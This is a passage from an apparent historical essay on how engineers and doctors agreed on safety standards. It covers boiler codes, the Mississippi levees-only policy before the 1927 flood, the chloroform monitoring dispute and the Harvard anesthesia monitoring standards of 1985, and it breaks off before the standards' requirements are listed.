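Inspection had worked without a theory of explosions because most dangerous faults were visible. Inspectors could not see the cracks in lap joints, so the remedy had to be a rule about how makers built boilers. Such a rule could be useful even if people disagreed about the exact cause. In 2010, a steam enthusiast commenting on a reprint of the Locomotive article argued that the cracks started because makers had punched the rivet holes instead of drilling them, which hardened the metal, and not because the plates overlapped. If he was right, a rule against large lap-jointed boilers would still have removed many of the dangerous ones, along with some that were sound.

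### Who wrote the Massachusetts rules

After a boiler exploded in 1906 at another shoe factory, in Lynn, the governor of Massachusetts demanded action in his inaugural address. The state then created a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908.

Accounts differ on who created the board, even among publications of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded in 1880. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* says the society assembled the board and the legislature endorsed its work. Budimir (2025), in *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history*, also credits the society with the rules. ASME's *Engineering History* says Massachusetts itself set up the board.

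The second version is almost certainly right. The National Board Bulletin (2005) traces the board to two years of work by legislators, and the board is still a state body. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, the state fire marshal appoints its five members: a state inspector, who serves as chair, an operating engineer, and one representative each of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers. The confusion probably arose because John Stevens, a former member of the board, later chaired the committee that wrote ASME's own code.

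### The ASME code and its opponents

Ohio passed its own boiler law in 1911, and manufacturers faced the prospect of different rules in every state. The head of a society that campaigned for uniform laws later described a boiler with twenty-two stamps, one for each standard it met. Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a common code in 1911. ASME appointed a committee that September and published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915.

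The proposal had opponents. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted their own inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to the society in 1914 to protest against what ASME summarises as "propaganda for state control of boiler design". He also accused the society of underhanded dealings and trying to sabotage his company.

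The committee included boiler makers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer. It also recruited an advisory committee of engineers, whose members are listed in the copy of the code in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916). Four came from the society's railroad sub-committee. Others represented boiler users, insurers, several kinds of manufacturer and the makers of threshing machines, which ran on portable steam engines. They approved the rules unanimously.

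Several features of the code made that easier. It applied only to stationary boilers, not locomotives, and had separate rules for boilers already in use. The committee wrote that it had tried to avoid "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice", so the code could not be far ahead of what good manufacturers were already doing. The committee also asked for a permanent committee that would revise the rules and hold a hearing for all interested parties at least once every two years. Isambard Kingdom Brunel had warned that rules for bridges would turn the errors of the day into law. Regular revision partly addressed that complaint, but not Parker's objection to state control as such.

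The society could not enforce its code and depended on states to adopt it. In 1916, for example, California drafted orders that incorporated the code with a few changes. Any new boiler without the ASME stamp would need a special joint inspection and a factor of safety of at least 6. Boilers already in the state could stay in use if an inspector found them safe. The state would accept insurers' inspections in place of its own if the inspectors passed a state examination and the insurers reported every boiler they refused to cover. Boilers on interstate locomotives and those used only for farming would be exempt.

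The California Industrial Accident Commission asked two sub-committees to draft its boiler safety orders, and their members included boilermakers and steam engineers from the trade unions. ASME's committees had no union representatives, although boiler operators were the people closest to the boilers when they exploded.

### Whether the code made boilers safer

ASME counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. Today 49 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code, and serious failures are rare. ASME calls the record of equipment built to the code "outstanding", but gives no yearly counts to compare with those from the 1880s. The evidence that the code improved safety is therefore weaker than the evidence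 that the steamboat law of 1852 did.

Boilers also changed for reasons that had little to do with the code. Steel had been replacing wrought iron since before 1900. Manufacturers sold more water-tube boilers, which hold their water in many small tubes, so a break usually stays local. In the 1930s they began to weld boiler drums instead of riveting them and to check the welds with X-rays, which could reveal flaws that nobody at Brockton could have seen. Insurers had also been inspecting boilers for almost fifty years before the code appeared.

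Rules about construction could directly prevent only some explosions. In Marten's records, faulty construction and weak internal tubes caused 244 of the 649 explosions with a known cause, or 38 per cent, and some of those were really due to neglected repair. Most of the rest came from wear, excess pressure and low water, which depended on how the owner maintained the boiler and who was watching it.

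## How engineers agreed on a flood policy that failed

The American boiler code came with a plan for regular revision, but the engineers in charge of the lower Mississippi had no such plan for their flood policy. By the late 1890s, the only flood defenses they would build were levees, the earth banks that keep a river off the land beside it. They kept to that policy for about thirty years while flood levels rose.

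### Three plans for the river

The Mississippi drains 41 per cent of the continental United States, and its flow varies from about 70,000 cubic feet per second at low water to more than 2.3 million in flood. In 1850 Congress paid for a survey of how to control the river. The Secretary of War split the money between civilian and army engineers, and so got two competing plans (Camillo and Pearcy, *Upon Their Shoulders*, 2004).

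Charles Ellet, the civilian, reported in 1852 that levees alone could not control the floods. He wanted better levees, reservoirs upstream to hold water back, and larger outlets to let it escape. One outlet was the Atchafalaya, a river that branches off the Mississippi towards the Gulf of Mexico, and another would be a new channel into Lake Borgne, near New Orleans. Ellet admitted that he had made few detailed measurements.

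Captain Andrew Humphreys and Lieutenant Henry Abbot spent nearly eleven years on their 500-page report of 1861. It rejected reservoirs and artificial outlets as too expensive or too dangerous, and recommended levees with a few natural outlets left open. Engineers around the world admired it. In 1917 a government hydrographer, Marshall Leighton, complained that American engineers had treated this extraordinary beginning as "a finality".

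The third plan came from James Eads, the self-taught engineer who built the bridge at St. Louis. In the 1870s sandbars were blocking the river's mouth. Humphreys, by then head of the Army Corps of Engineers, wanted to dig a canal around them. Eads proposed jetties, which would narrow the river until the current cleared its own channel, and he asked for no payment unless they worked. Humphreys predicted that the bar would form again further out. The channel was 7.5 feet deep when Eads began and at least 26 feet deep when he finished in 1879. *A Referendum on the River* (2013) describes the dispute as a national referendum on technology and nature. For engineers, the deeper channel was strong evidence that confining the Mississippi could deepen it. Eads now wanted to confine the whole lower river and close its outlets, so that floods would dig a bed deep enough to make levees unnecessary.

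### Why a confined river might dig its own bed

A river's flow equals its width times its depth times its speed. A stretch 4,000 feet wide and 50 feet deep, moving at 5 feet per second, carries a million cubic feet per second. If engineers narrow it to 3,000 feet, the same flow at the same depth has to move at 6.7 feet per second. Faster water can carry more sediment, so it wears away the bed. The current slows as the channel deepens, and returns to 5 feet per second at a depth of about 67 feet. If the surface has stayed at its old level, the bed is now 17 feet lower.

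By the same reasoning, Eads's supporters concluded that outlets would eventually make floods higher. An outlet lowers a flood at once, but the river below it carries less water and moves more slowly, so it drops sediment and its bed rises.

The argument's weak point was its step from jetties to levees. Jetties narrow a river at every water level, but levees stand on top of the banks and confine the water only during floods. General Cyrus Comstock, an army engineer who had supported the jetties, objected that levees were "out of contact with the low-water river". Until the bed deepened, any floodwater that the levees kept in the channel would raise the river's surface.

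Humphreys and Abbot had believed that the riverbed was tough blue clay, which the current could hardly wear away. In 1881 engineers made 83 borings, many of them more than 200 feet deep, and found no clay bed anywhere on the lower river. This meant that floods could scour the riverbed, but the borings could not show whether levees would make them scour it enough.

### How the commission came to rely on levees

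In 1879 Congress created the Mississippi River Commission, with three army engineers, one member from the government's coastal survey and three civilians. Its members included Eads and Comstock. John Barry's *Rising Tide*, the best-known history of the 1927 flood, emphasizes the feud between Eads and Humphreys. The Wilson Quarterly's review, *Come Hell & High Water*, found that Barry did not make the reasons for the levee policy entirely clear, though he pointed to the money people could make by draining the flood plain.

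Camillo and Pearcy argue that the commission came to rely on levees alone gradually and without planning to, over the two decades after 1880. They dispute the common charge that it hastily adopted "levees only" that year. As the commission's historian and an army colleague, they had some reason to defend it, but they also record its mistakes at length. The commission's early levees were meant to hold only ordinary floods, and it left open the Atchafalaya and a seven-mile gap in the levees at Cypress Creek, Arkansas.

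The feud explains only how this began. It led engineers to spend their energy attacking or defending the 1861 report instead of adding to it. But Humphreys retired two days after the commission was created, and Eads missed most of its early meetings and resigned in 1883, complaining that it would not close the outlets.

Limits on federal spending explain more. Many congressmen believed that the Constitution let them pay for navigation but not for protecting private land. From 1881 to 1890, Congress barred the commission from spending money on levees except "as a means of deepening or improving the channel". So the legal case for federal levees rested on the scour theory, and an engineer who doubted it was arguing against money that the valley's landowners badly needed. The commission's closest allies in Congress also opposed the more expensive alternatives. But cost cannot be the whole explanation.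 John Cowden, who promoted outlets, said a practical test of one would cost $250,000, a quarter of the commission's 1881 appropriation, but the House voted down a proposal to let him start.

The evidence available in 1880 also favoured levees. The best survey of the river recommended them, and the jetties had worked. Even Comstock, who filed a minority report, agreed that engineers should generally avoid outlets. Levees were familiar, too. The French had built the first ones at New Orleans in 1717, and planters later used slave labour to extend them cheaply. *Levees, Slavery, and Maintenance* (Davis, 2018) connects this history with the levees' upkeep.

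The agreement on levees was thus incompletely theorized, like the millers' agreement on sweeping. Eads's followers wanted levees to deepen the channel, shipping interests hoped they would help boats, and planters wanted dry fields. Comstock thought they protected land but did little for navigation. All of them could vote for a levee without agreeing on whether it would eventually lower floods or raise them.

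### Higher floods, and what the commission made of them

After floods in 1882, 1883 and 1884, gauge readings along the river suggested that flood levels were rising. Comstock and one colleague blamed the levees. The majority blamed the closing of outlets and expected the river to deepen its bed in time. By the mid-1890s the commission admitted that levees had made floods higher, but wrote that how far the bed would sink to compensate, and when, were "questions not yet answered by experience". Since nobody had said when the bed would deepen, no flood could prove the theory wrong.

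The floods that followed gave it several chances to reconsider:

| Flood | What happened | The commission's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | Peak flow was below that of 1882, but the river set records at most places from the Arkansas River to New Orleans | There were only 53 breaks, against 284 in 1882; levees should be higher and stronger |
| 1897 | Volume was probably below that of 1882, but the river at Helena, Arkansas, rose more than 3.5 feet above its record | Levees were not high or strong enough |
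| 1903 | The river broke through again | Levees were unfinished |
| 1912 | Fifteen breaks; about $41 million of damage | The river had reached the height that engineers predicted for a fully confined 1882 flood |
| 1922 | Flow was well below that of 1912 or 1916, but the river set records everywhere below the White River | Levees had held for 700 miles before the first break |

These comparisons are weaker evidence against the policy than they seem. In 1882 a lot of water escaped through the breaks, so a smaller flood could easily rise higher behind sounder levees. Both sides expected that at first. A fair test would have compared the river's height at the same place and flow over many years, to see whether the bed was deepening.

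The commission still supported levees in 1912, but its argument for them had also changed. Its president, Colonel Townsend, no longer relied on the claim that the river would deepen its own bed. He argued that engineers now knew how high a confined flood would rise and could build levees to that height. The predictions he cited included one by Comstock, who had retired in 1895 after disagreeing with the majority on seven of the commission's first eight reports.

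The 1922 flood also tested outlets. In 1921, local levee boards had closed the gap at Cypress Creek with the commission's consent, although more than 330,000 cubic feet per second had flowed through that part of the valley in 1916. The flood then threatened New Orleans until a levee broke 12 miles downstream, which lowered the river at the city by 1.6 feet. John Ockerson, the commission's firmest believer in levees, replied that the city had still had nearly 2.5 feet to spare.

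### Why the reviews changed nothing

The commission supplied most of the evidence for reviews of the policy, and often the reviewers. In 1898 a Senate subcommittee toured the river on the commission's steamer and then endorsed levees. After the floods of 1912 and 1913, President Wilson asked for a report on the alternatives, and Townsend wrote it. In 1915 the American Society of Civil Engineers set up a committee to study flood control. Townsend chaired it, and Ockerson was a member. The committee called levees the only sure protection on rivers like the lower Mississippi, but warned that engineers had far too little data. *Mississippi River Flood Control*, an army account, lists reservoirs, floodways, reforestation and shortcuts across the river's bends among the ideas the commission rejected.

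One member, Robert Taylor, an old associate of Eads, did change his mind. After 31 years of service, he argued that a spillway, a controlled opening in the levee, could relieve New Orleans without harming the channel. In 1914 the commission's secretary, Major Smith, proposed one that could carry 230,000 cubic feet per second, but said he could find no suitable site. Ockerson reviewed the study and wrote a resolution condemning spillways. Taylor had retired by then, and the commission passed the resolution unanimously.

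The civil engineer John Freeman campaigned for a national laboratory where engineers could test such ideas on model rivers, as Germans had done since 1898. At Senate hearings in 1922 Ockerson was the only witness against it, saying that the commission already worked "in nature's own laboratory, the river itself". Townsend argued more convincingly that a model could not accurately reproduce the river's bed or flow. But experiments on the river itself were slow and dangerous, and the commission had allowed very few. In 1925 it let Louisiana lower 11 miles of levee below New Orleans as a trial, while recording its belief that this would not help.

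The courts put no pressure on the commission either. In 1916, in Cubbins v. Mississippi River Commission, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the commission was not liable for flood damage connected with its levees. Most of the loss from a failed levee fell on the people behind it, whereas a boiler insurer lost its own money when it misjudged a boiler. Local landowners had paid more than $91 million for levees between 1882 and the First World War. They had strong reasons to demand more federal help, and the quickest way to get it was to finish the levee system they already had.

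The plan had no reviewer from outside the commission with the power to change it, and no one had agreed in advance what result would count as failure. Congress finally ordered a study of spillways in 1926 and gave it to the Corps of Engineers instead of the commission. The study had only just begun that autumn when heavy rain soaked much of the river's basin. In its annual report that October, the commission concluded that the lower valley had adequate protection.

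### The 1927 flood

The first levee on the Mississippi broke on 8 April 1927. By the end of May there had been 17 breaks on the river and more than 200 on its tributaries. Camillo and Pearcy report that the water covered nearly 23,000 square miles, killed up to 500 people and drove about 600,000 into refugee camps. Some places stayed flooded until August, according to ENR's *Great Mississippi Flood of 1927 Shifted Responsibility to Feds*, and tens of thousands of Black residents moved to northern and midwestern cities rather than return to sharecropping.

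Some engineers measured more than 3 million cubic feet per second where the Arkansas joins the Mississippi, a third more than in the great flood of 1882. None of the measures the commission had rejected would have contained that much water on its own. Smith's spillway, for example, could have taken less than 8 per cent of it, and would have been too far downstream to help most of the people who lost their homes. The commission's mistake was having no plan for water that the levees could not hold.

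Jenkins and Gray (2025) describe the Flood Control Act of 1928 as the law that abandoned the levees-only policy and as one of three landmark laws that made flood control a federal responsibility. The Act authorised $325 million for larger levees and for floodways, strips of land where engineers can deliberately release water before it breaks out somewhere worse. Engineers rarely use the floodways. At the time of PBS's *As Mississippi Rises, Flood Historian Discusses Great Flood of 1927*, they had opened the one through central Louisiana only once, in 1973. They also use reservoirs on the tributaries to delay water on its way to the main river, as Ellet had proposed in 1852.

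Levees are still the largest part of the system. A typical levee near Greenville, Mississippi, was 22 feet high in 1927 and is 30 feet high today, with more than twice as much earth per mile, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *MRT Levees*.

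## The dispute over chloroform and ether

On 28 January 1848, the surgeon Thomas Meggison gave chloroform to Hannah Greener, a fifteen-year-old girl who lived near Newcastle, so that his assistant could remove one of her toenails. She died within three minutes. Unlike the Mississippi engineers, who agreed on one policy and kept it too long, the doctors who argued over deaths like Greener's never agreed on one. For more than sixty years, some taught that whoever gives chloroform should watch only the patient's breathing, while others taught that he should also feel the pulse.

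Meggison testified at the inquest that he sat Greener in a chair and held a tablecloth with about a teaspoonful of chloroform to her nose (Little 1985, in *Classical Anesthesia Files*). After half a minute her arm stiffened, and he told his assistant to begin. She jerked at the incision, and then her face went white. Meggison threw water at her, gave her brandy, laid her on the floor and tried to bleed her. She had survived a similar operation under ether a few months earlier.

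Sir John Fife, who carried out the autopsy, found her lungs congested and blamed the chloroform. According to *The short, tragic life of Robert M. Glover* (2004), Glover, who had discovered chloroform's anesthetic effect in 1842, helped Fife and influenced his conclusion. The jury agreed with Fife and cleared Meggison. James Young Simpson, the Edinburgh professor who had introduced chloroform to medicine two months earlier, replied that the brandy and water had choked her.

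John Snow, a London doctor, blamed an overdose, but he changed his mind about how it had killed her. In a letter to the Lancet that February, *The fatal chloroform case at Newcastle*, he attributed her death to a kind of asphyxia. By 1852, in *On the cause and prevention of death from chloroform*, he thought it extremely probable that her heart had stopped first. Nobody had checked her pulse after she turned pale, so the testimony was consistent with either explanation.

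### Why chloroform replaced ether

William Morton, a Boston dentist, demonstrated ether in public in October 1846. A letter describing the demonstration reached London in December, and surgeons there tried ether at once. But ether has a clinging smell, which Simpson disliked in the delivery room. According to Buxton's *A Note Concerning the Action of Chloroform*, a Liverpool chemist named Waldie suggested chloroform instead, and Simpson and two colleagues tested it by inhaling it themselves. Simpson announced it in November 1847.

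Within a short time, chloroform had almost replaced ether in Europe, as Snow reported in *On the fatal cases of inhalation of chloroform* (1849). He calculated that an adult needed less than a tenth as much chloroform as ether by volume, and that 12 breaths of air saturated with chloroform had the same effect as 32 breaths with ether. This strength also made it easier to give too much. An overdose of ether usually stopped the breathing while the heart kept beating, which left time to revive the patient. By March 1849, Snow knew of only one death caused by ether.

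### Two ways to give chloroform

Simpson poured chloroform onto a handkerchief and considered it an advantage that he needed no apparatus. He and the Edinburgh surgeon James Syme taught that chloroform kills by stopping the breathing. If they were right, a doctor who kept the air passages clear and stopped the chloroform as soon as breathing faltered would never lose a patient. The heart would fail last, so a change in the pulse would come too late to be a useful warning. Syme's former pupil Edward Lawrie, who ran a medical school in Hyderabad, India, did not allow his students to feel the pulse at all, as he explained in a speech printed in *Chloroform Administration* (1889).

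Snow thought that the strength of the vapour determined how chloroform killed. When he gave cats and rabbits air containing no more than about 5 per cent vapour, their breathing stopped first, and he could hear the heart for another minute or two. Artificial respiration easily revived them. At 10 per cent or more, heart and breathing stopped at about the same time, and nothing revived them. He showed a medical society the difference by giving two small birds equal doses of chloroform. One died within half a minute in a jar of 100 cubic inches. The other, in a jar six times as large, gradually lost consciousness and recovered when he took it out.

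He also estimated how much chloroform an adult's blood holds at each stage, measured in minims (a minim is roughly a drop):

| Chloroform in the blood | Effect |
|---|---|
| 12 minims | The mind wanders |
| 18 minims | Insensible enough for most operations |
| 24 minims | Completely insensible, with relaxed muscles |
| A little over 30 minims | Breathing stops |
| 36 or 37 minims | The heart stops |

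After a doctor took the handkerchief away, the patient might still absorb another 12 minims of chloroform from the vapour in his lungs over the next twenty seconds or so. That could take him from 18 minims to 30 and perhaps stop his breathing, or from 24 to 36 and stop his heart. Snow therefore wanted doctors to use an inhaler that diluted the vapour with air. His own had a jacket of cold water to slow the evaporation.

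In *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851), Snow told doctors to watch the breathing and the eye rather than rely on the pulse. He wrote that in weak vapour the pulse outlasts the breathing, and that in strong vapour the heart may stop without warning. Later London teachers shared his belief that chloroform could stop the heart directly, but according to Lawrie, they expected a careful doctor to examine the heart beforehand and keep feeling the pulse.

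Both schools wanted doctors to watch the breathing, but each thought the other's precautions killed people, which made it harder to agree on watching everything. The three imaginary millers could agree to sweep because none of them thought that sweeping caused fires. Lawrie believed that a doctor who attended to the pulse would miss a change in the breathing, and that an inhaler was one more distraction. Snow blamed the use of a handkerchief to give chloroform. He listed thirteen deaths and knew the method used in twelve, ten of which involved a handkerchief or napkin. This was weaker evidence than he thought, because he did not know how many patients had safely inhaled chloroform by each method.

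Courts did not choose between the methods either. In Strasbourg, a practitioner named Kobelt stood trial for homicide. He had given a woman chloroform on a handkerchief and pulled three teeth before he realised that something was wrong. The presiding judge told him he should have been watching her pulse and breathing. But Professor Sédillot testified that Kobelt had followed "a practice very habitually employed, and even recommended, by eminent practitioners", and the court acquitted him. In England, the Bolam test would later give doctors much the same protection if respected colleagues supported what they had done.

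### The committees and the dogs

In 1864 a committee of the Royal Medical and Chirurgical Society in London largely confirmed Snow's view. It found that the strongest doses killed animals by stopping the heart. Moderate doses weakened the heart, and breathing generally stopped before the heartbeat did.

The British Medical Association had appointed a second committee by 1878, according to *Inquiries Concerning Anæsthetics*. It worked in Glasgow and reported in 1880. Its members opened the chests of animals, kept them alive with artificial respiration, and watched the heart directly. Under chloroform the right side of the heart swelled with blood and the heart soon stopped, but they could give ether indefinitely without disturbing the heart. They also recorded sudden drops in blood pressure under chloroform. But in most of the animals that chloroform killed, breathing stopped before the heart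 did, so the Edinburgh school could still defend its position.

Lawrie wanted to prove Syme right. In 1888 he persuaded the government of the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, to appoint a commission. *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform* (1889) describes experiments on 141 dogs in four series. The commissioners gave some dogs chloroform until the dogs died, and gave others large doses, repeated small doses, or concentrated vapour without air. They concluded that chloroform could not kill as long as breathing continued. Lawrie said this matched his experience of giving chloroform 40,000 or 50,000 times without a death.

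London doctors objected that dogs were not people and that British journals had not published the full report. The Nizam then paid £1,000 for the Lancet to send its own expert. It chose Thomas Lauder Brunton. *Sir Thomas Lauder Brunton, F.R.S. (1844-1916) about his visit to Hyderabad* (Ala, Ramachari and Kumar, 2010) describes him as a recognised authority on heart drugs. He arrived in October 1889 believing that chloroform could stop the heart before it stopped the breathing.

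The second commission used 430 animals, including monkeys, for its chloroform experiments alone. The animals varied in health and in whether they had eaten. The commissioners damaged some animals' hearts with phosphorus beforehand, and recorded blood pressure continuously in more than 130 experiments. They also stimulated the vagus, a nerve that slows the heart, and found that this seemed to protect the animals because less chloroform reached the brain. In every death they observed closely, breathing stopped before the heart, and Brunton changed his mind. According to *Hyderabad Chloroform Commission* (1890), the commissioners drew up fourteen practical rules and promised that doctors who followed them could give chloroform with "absolute safety".

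### Why Hyderabad settled nothing

Other experimenters got different results. *Some Points in the Ether-Chloroform Controversy* reports that Wood and Hare in America and McWilliam in Britain still found that chloroform powerfully depressed the heart. The Nizam commissioned further studies, which also emphasised chloroform's depressant effects. By March 1892 a writer in *The Chloroform and Ether Controversy* thought the dispute "leaves off where it began".

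Buxton, a London anesthetist, argued that 500 animals were too few. He put the death rate among patients at one in 2,500 to 3,000. At that rate, even if dogs were as vulnerable as people, the chance of 500 ordinary administrations passing without a death would be more than 80 per cent. This was not quite fair to the commission, whose members killed most of their animals on purpose and so found out what happens when someone keeps giving chloroform until it kills. But most of the deaths that alarmed surgeons happened suddenly, early on, after very little chloroform. Snow had collected fifty deaths by 1858, and about forty were of this kind.

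The commission may have seen such deaths without recognising them. Some of its animals died unexpectedly, and it blamed careless monitoring of their breathing or "a reckless administration of chloroform" to stop them struggling. Buxton suspected that their hearts had failed, but nobody had recorded enough to tell.

The Lancet then sent questionnaires to every hospital in the United Kingdom with more than ten beds, and to many abroad. Buxton compiled the answers. *The "Lancet" and the Hyderabad Commissions on Chloroform* (1897) reports that in most of the fatal chloroform cases, doctors said the heart had stopped before the breathing. This was evidence about people, but it came from doctors' accounts of emergencies, and a doctor feeling the pulse is more likely to notice when it stops.

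### Levy's experiments

Around 1911 Alfred Goodman Levy, another London anesthetist, found a cause of sudden death that both schools had missed. Krikler, in *Development of the understanding of arrhythmias during the last 100 years*, credits Levy and the heart specialist Thomas Lewis with showing experimentally that chloroform can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle of the heart's main pumping chambers quivers instead of contracting together and the heart stops pumping blood.

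The timing of the fibrillation was surprising. In 1914 Levy told the Royal Society of Medicine that it could occur when a patient struggled early on, when the anesthetist took the chloroform away or abruptly gave it again, or after a painful stimulus under light anesthesia. According to an abstract of Levy (1922), in *Chloroform anaesthesia*, he considered light, intermittent chloroform more dangerous than an overdose. Greener's death fits this view well, since she had inhaled for about half a minute, jerked at the first cut, and turned white. This explanation can't be proved, because nobody could have recorded her heartbeat in 1848.

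If Levy was right, both schools had given some useful advice for the wrong reasons, and some dangerous advice. The Edinburgh school was wrong that breathing always stops first. But the Hyderabad rules told doctors not to operate until the patient was fully under and not to let him half wake, which would have avoided some of the most dangerous moments. They also told doctors to take the inhaler away during struggles, which could create such a moment. London doctors were right to fear for the heart, but feeling the pulse could give little warning of fibrillation. Anesthetists who feared an overdose had tried to give as little chloroform as possible, which could leave patients in the light anesthesia Levy warned against.

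The historian Lawrence notes that Levy's experiments are often credited with ending chloroform's use, though doctors used it widely until the 1950s. Levy had explained why patients died, but anyone who had given chloroform for years without a death could still trust his own method.

### Why the two standards lasted

Deaths were too rare for doctors to learn much from their own patients. At one death in 3,000, a doctor who gave chloroform three times a week would see one about every nineteen years. *Chloroform Deaths* describes practitioners who gave it thousands of times without a death, then lost a patient without warning. Comparing two methods would have taken far more patients than any one doctor had. If one method killed one patient in 2,500 and another killed half as many, the expected totals after 25,000 patients each would be ten deaths and five, a difference that chance could easily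 produce.

At the usual rate, Lawrie's 40,000 to 50,000 administrations of chloroform should have caused between 13 and 20 deaths, so luck could hardly explain why he reported none. Without an independent record, nobody could tell whether his method was safer, his patients differed from London's, or he had missed deaths or attributed them to something else.

Doctors had no agreed way to count their cases, which made it hard to pool them. An 1852 list of deaths, reprinted in *Anesthesia*, by its own account left out at least five well-authenticated English ones. Snow excluded the death of a dentist's patient, which he attributed to fright. A later count found 20 to 36 chloroform deaths a year in England during the 1880s but omitted Scotland, where Simpson and Syme had taught, so it could not show whether their method was safer. The number of survivors was even harder to establish because lists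 of chloroform deaths, unlike Frank Hamilton's fracture tables, recorded only the failures. The British Medical Association did not give hospitals uniform record books for anesthetics until 1892, according to *Deaths from Chloroform*.

Loyalty to teachers mattered too, though probably less. Lawrie said he had simply carried out Simpson and Syme's principles in India. But the Hyderabad experiments also persuaded Brunton, who had no such loyalty, even though they were badly suited to the question.

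Doctors could have avoided much of the danger by going back to ether, even without agreeing on how chloroform killed. Buxton's survey found proportionately more deaths from chloroform than from any other anesthetic, and he thought ether was the safest for general surgery. Even Lawrie told the London schools to use ether if they would not change how they gave chloroform. But he believed his own method had already eliminated the risk, so he saw no reason to accept ether's disadvantages.

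## How anesthesiologists adopted monitoring standards

In March 1985 the anesthesia departments of Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted a list of what their doctors had to monitor during every operation. Doctors who gave chloroform had once argued for sixty years over whether to watch the breathing or the pulse, and the Harvard list required both. No trial had shown that the list would save lives. Nineteen months later the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted a national version, which nearly every anesthesiologist in the United States came to follow.

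### From counting deaths to counting near misses

In *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, Beecher and Todd (1954) reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952, and decided the main cause of each. The chloroform doctors never had such a count. Most of the patients who died were killed by the disease that had brought them to hospital. But anesthesia killed one in every 1,560 surgical patients, and in 1952 it killed 2.4 times as many people as polio. TIME's *Pain & Patience-Killer* reported that modern anesthesia was "still killing a shockingly high percentage of patients."

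A finding about muscle relaxants, which anesthetists had begun to use in 1942, caused the quarrel. These drugs relax the patient's muscles enough for surgeons to work under lighter anesthesia, but they also weaken the breathing muscles. Beecher and Todd found that death rates were six times higher with relaxants than without them, and that 63 per cent of the deaths came from respiratory failure, according to *Is lower-dose sugammadex a cost-saving strategy for reversal of deep neuromuscular block?* Some surgeons and anesthetists stopped using the drugs.

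Cullen (1964), in *Halothane*, considered the scare over relaxants an overreaction, and suspected that surgeons reconsidered partly because they missed the convenience. Many other things could have raised the death rate among patients who got relaxants. For example, surgeons presumably wanted the drugs most for long and difficult operations. But Cullen had no doubt that anesthetists were misusing them, and he thought the scare had made patients safer, "not because the drugs became safer but because they were better applied." An earlier series of 33,224 patients also suggested that misuse was the problem. None of the 6,000 physically fit patients who received a relaxant died, and in every death to which a relaxant contributed, someone had made a mistake.

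Beecher had trained as a surgeon and published the study in a surgical journal, which hurt his standing with anesthetists. Kopp (1999), in *Henry K. Beecher, M.D.*, still credits the study with doing more than any other to make them vigilant with muscle relaxants. Anesthetists could be vigilant whether they thought the drug was poisonous or their colleagues were careless.

Deaths were still too rare for a single hospital to learn much from its own, so Jeffrey Cooper, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, studied near misses. He called an error or failure that could lead directly to harm if nobody caught it a "critical incident". For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), his team held 47 interviews with anesthesiologists at one teaching hospital and collected descriptions of 359 preventable incidents. Human error accounted for 82 per cent of them and outright equipment failure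 for 14 per cent, though badly designed equipment had contributed to many of the human errors. Frequent problems included disconnected breathing circuits, accidental changes in gas flow, and mistakes with drug syringes.

Interviews like these cannot reliably measure how often incidents happen, because people forget them or prefer not to mention them. But the interviews showed how accidents started, and one hospital could supply hundreds of examples even if it had only a handful of deaths.

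### Premiums and a television programme

Anesthesiologists also had a financial reason to worry. Ellison Pierce, ASA president in 1984, wrote in the ASA Newsletter (2002) that commercial insurers began to abandon malpractice cover in the mid-1970s, and that those that stayed raised premiums to several times their previous level. In many areas anesthesiologists paid two or three times the average for all doctors. By the early 1980s, Pierce wrote, they recognised that they had to do something drastic to stay insured.

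The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Settlement Little Comfort to Invalid's Family* describes the kind of case that frightened insurers. David Berg, a man at his physical peak, suffered severe brain damage within an hour, and legal papers called his condition "near-vegetative". His lawyer compared what happened to suffocation. Two surgeons, two nurses and an anesthesiologist were present, and at least five more doctors and nurses came in during the operation, but none of them could save him. In 1985 ECRI, an organisation that assesses medical technology, estimated that 1,000 preventable anesthetic deaths occurred each year. APSF Newsletter's *Deaths During General Anesthesia* put the yearly cost at $100 million, based on a reported average loss of $100,000 a case. It recommended ECRI's assessment to every anesthesiologist because the administrators who controlled hospital budgets would be reading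 it.

On 22 April 1982, ABC television broadcast "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". One patient in the programme was in a coma because an anesthesiologist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide at the end of an operation. An interviewee described a New York hospital where two people covered five operating rooms. Asked how they managed it, he said they "run quickly and pray a lot." For months afterwards, patients arriving for surgery asked whether the anesthetic was safe.

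Pierce had been collecting examples of mishaps since the mid-1960s, and his department had taken part in Cooper's early studies (APSF Newsletter, 2011). *Looking Back* (Pierce, 2007) calls the broadcast a watershed. Pierce, then the ASA's first vice president, took the opportunity to set up a committee on patient safety. In 1984 he, Cooper and a colleague brought about fifty anesthesiologists from five countries to Boston to discuss preventable deaths. They argued loudly, above all about monitoring equipment, and came closest to agreeing on definitions of outcome, morbidity and mortality. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) grew out of that meeting. Its founders kept it American because they expected international controversy to stop it from doing anything.

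### Writing the Harvard standards

The Harvard hospitals insured themselves through a company that the Harvard medical community owned, so they paid for every large payout themselves. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists made up 3 per cent of the faculty at the nine hospitals but accounted for more than 12 per cent of the payouts, according to Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. This disproportion roughly matched the national pattern.

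The insurer asked whether the accidents were preventable, and a committee of anesthesiologists chaired by John Eichhorn reviewed past claims and incidents. Cooper co-wrote the resulting paper. The committee concluded that most of the deaths and serious injuries had been preventable. In many of these cases the patient was not getting enough oxygen or not breathing adequately, and better monitoring would have warned someone in time to act.

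The committee then wrote down a minimum. Each department head had to approve it, with the agreement of most of the doctors in the department. It came into force on 25 March 1985, with revisions that July. These were the main requirements for general anesthesia:

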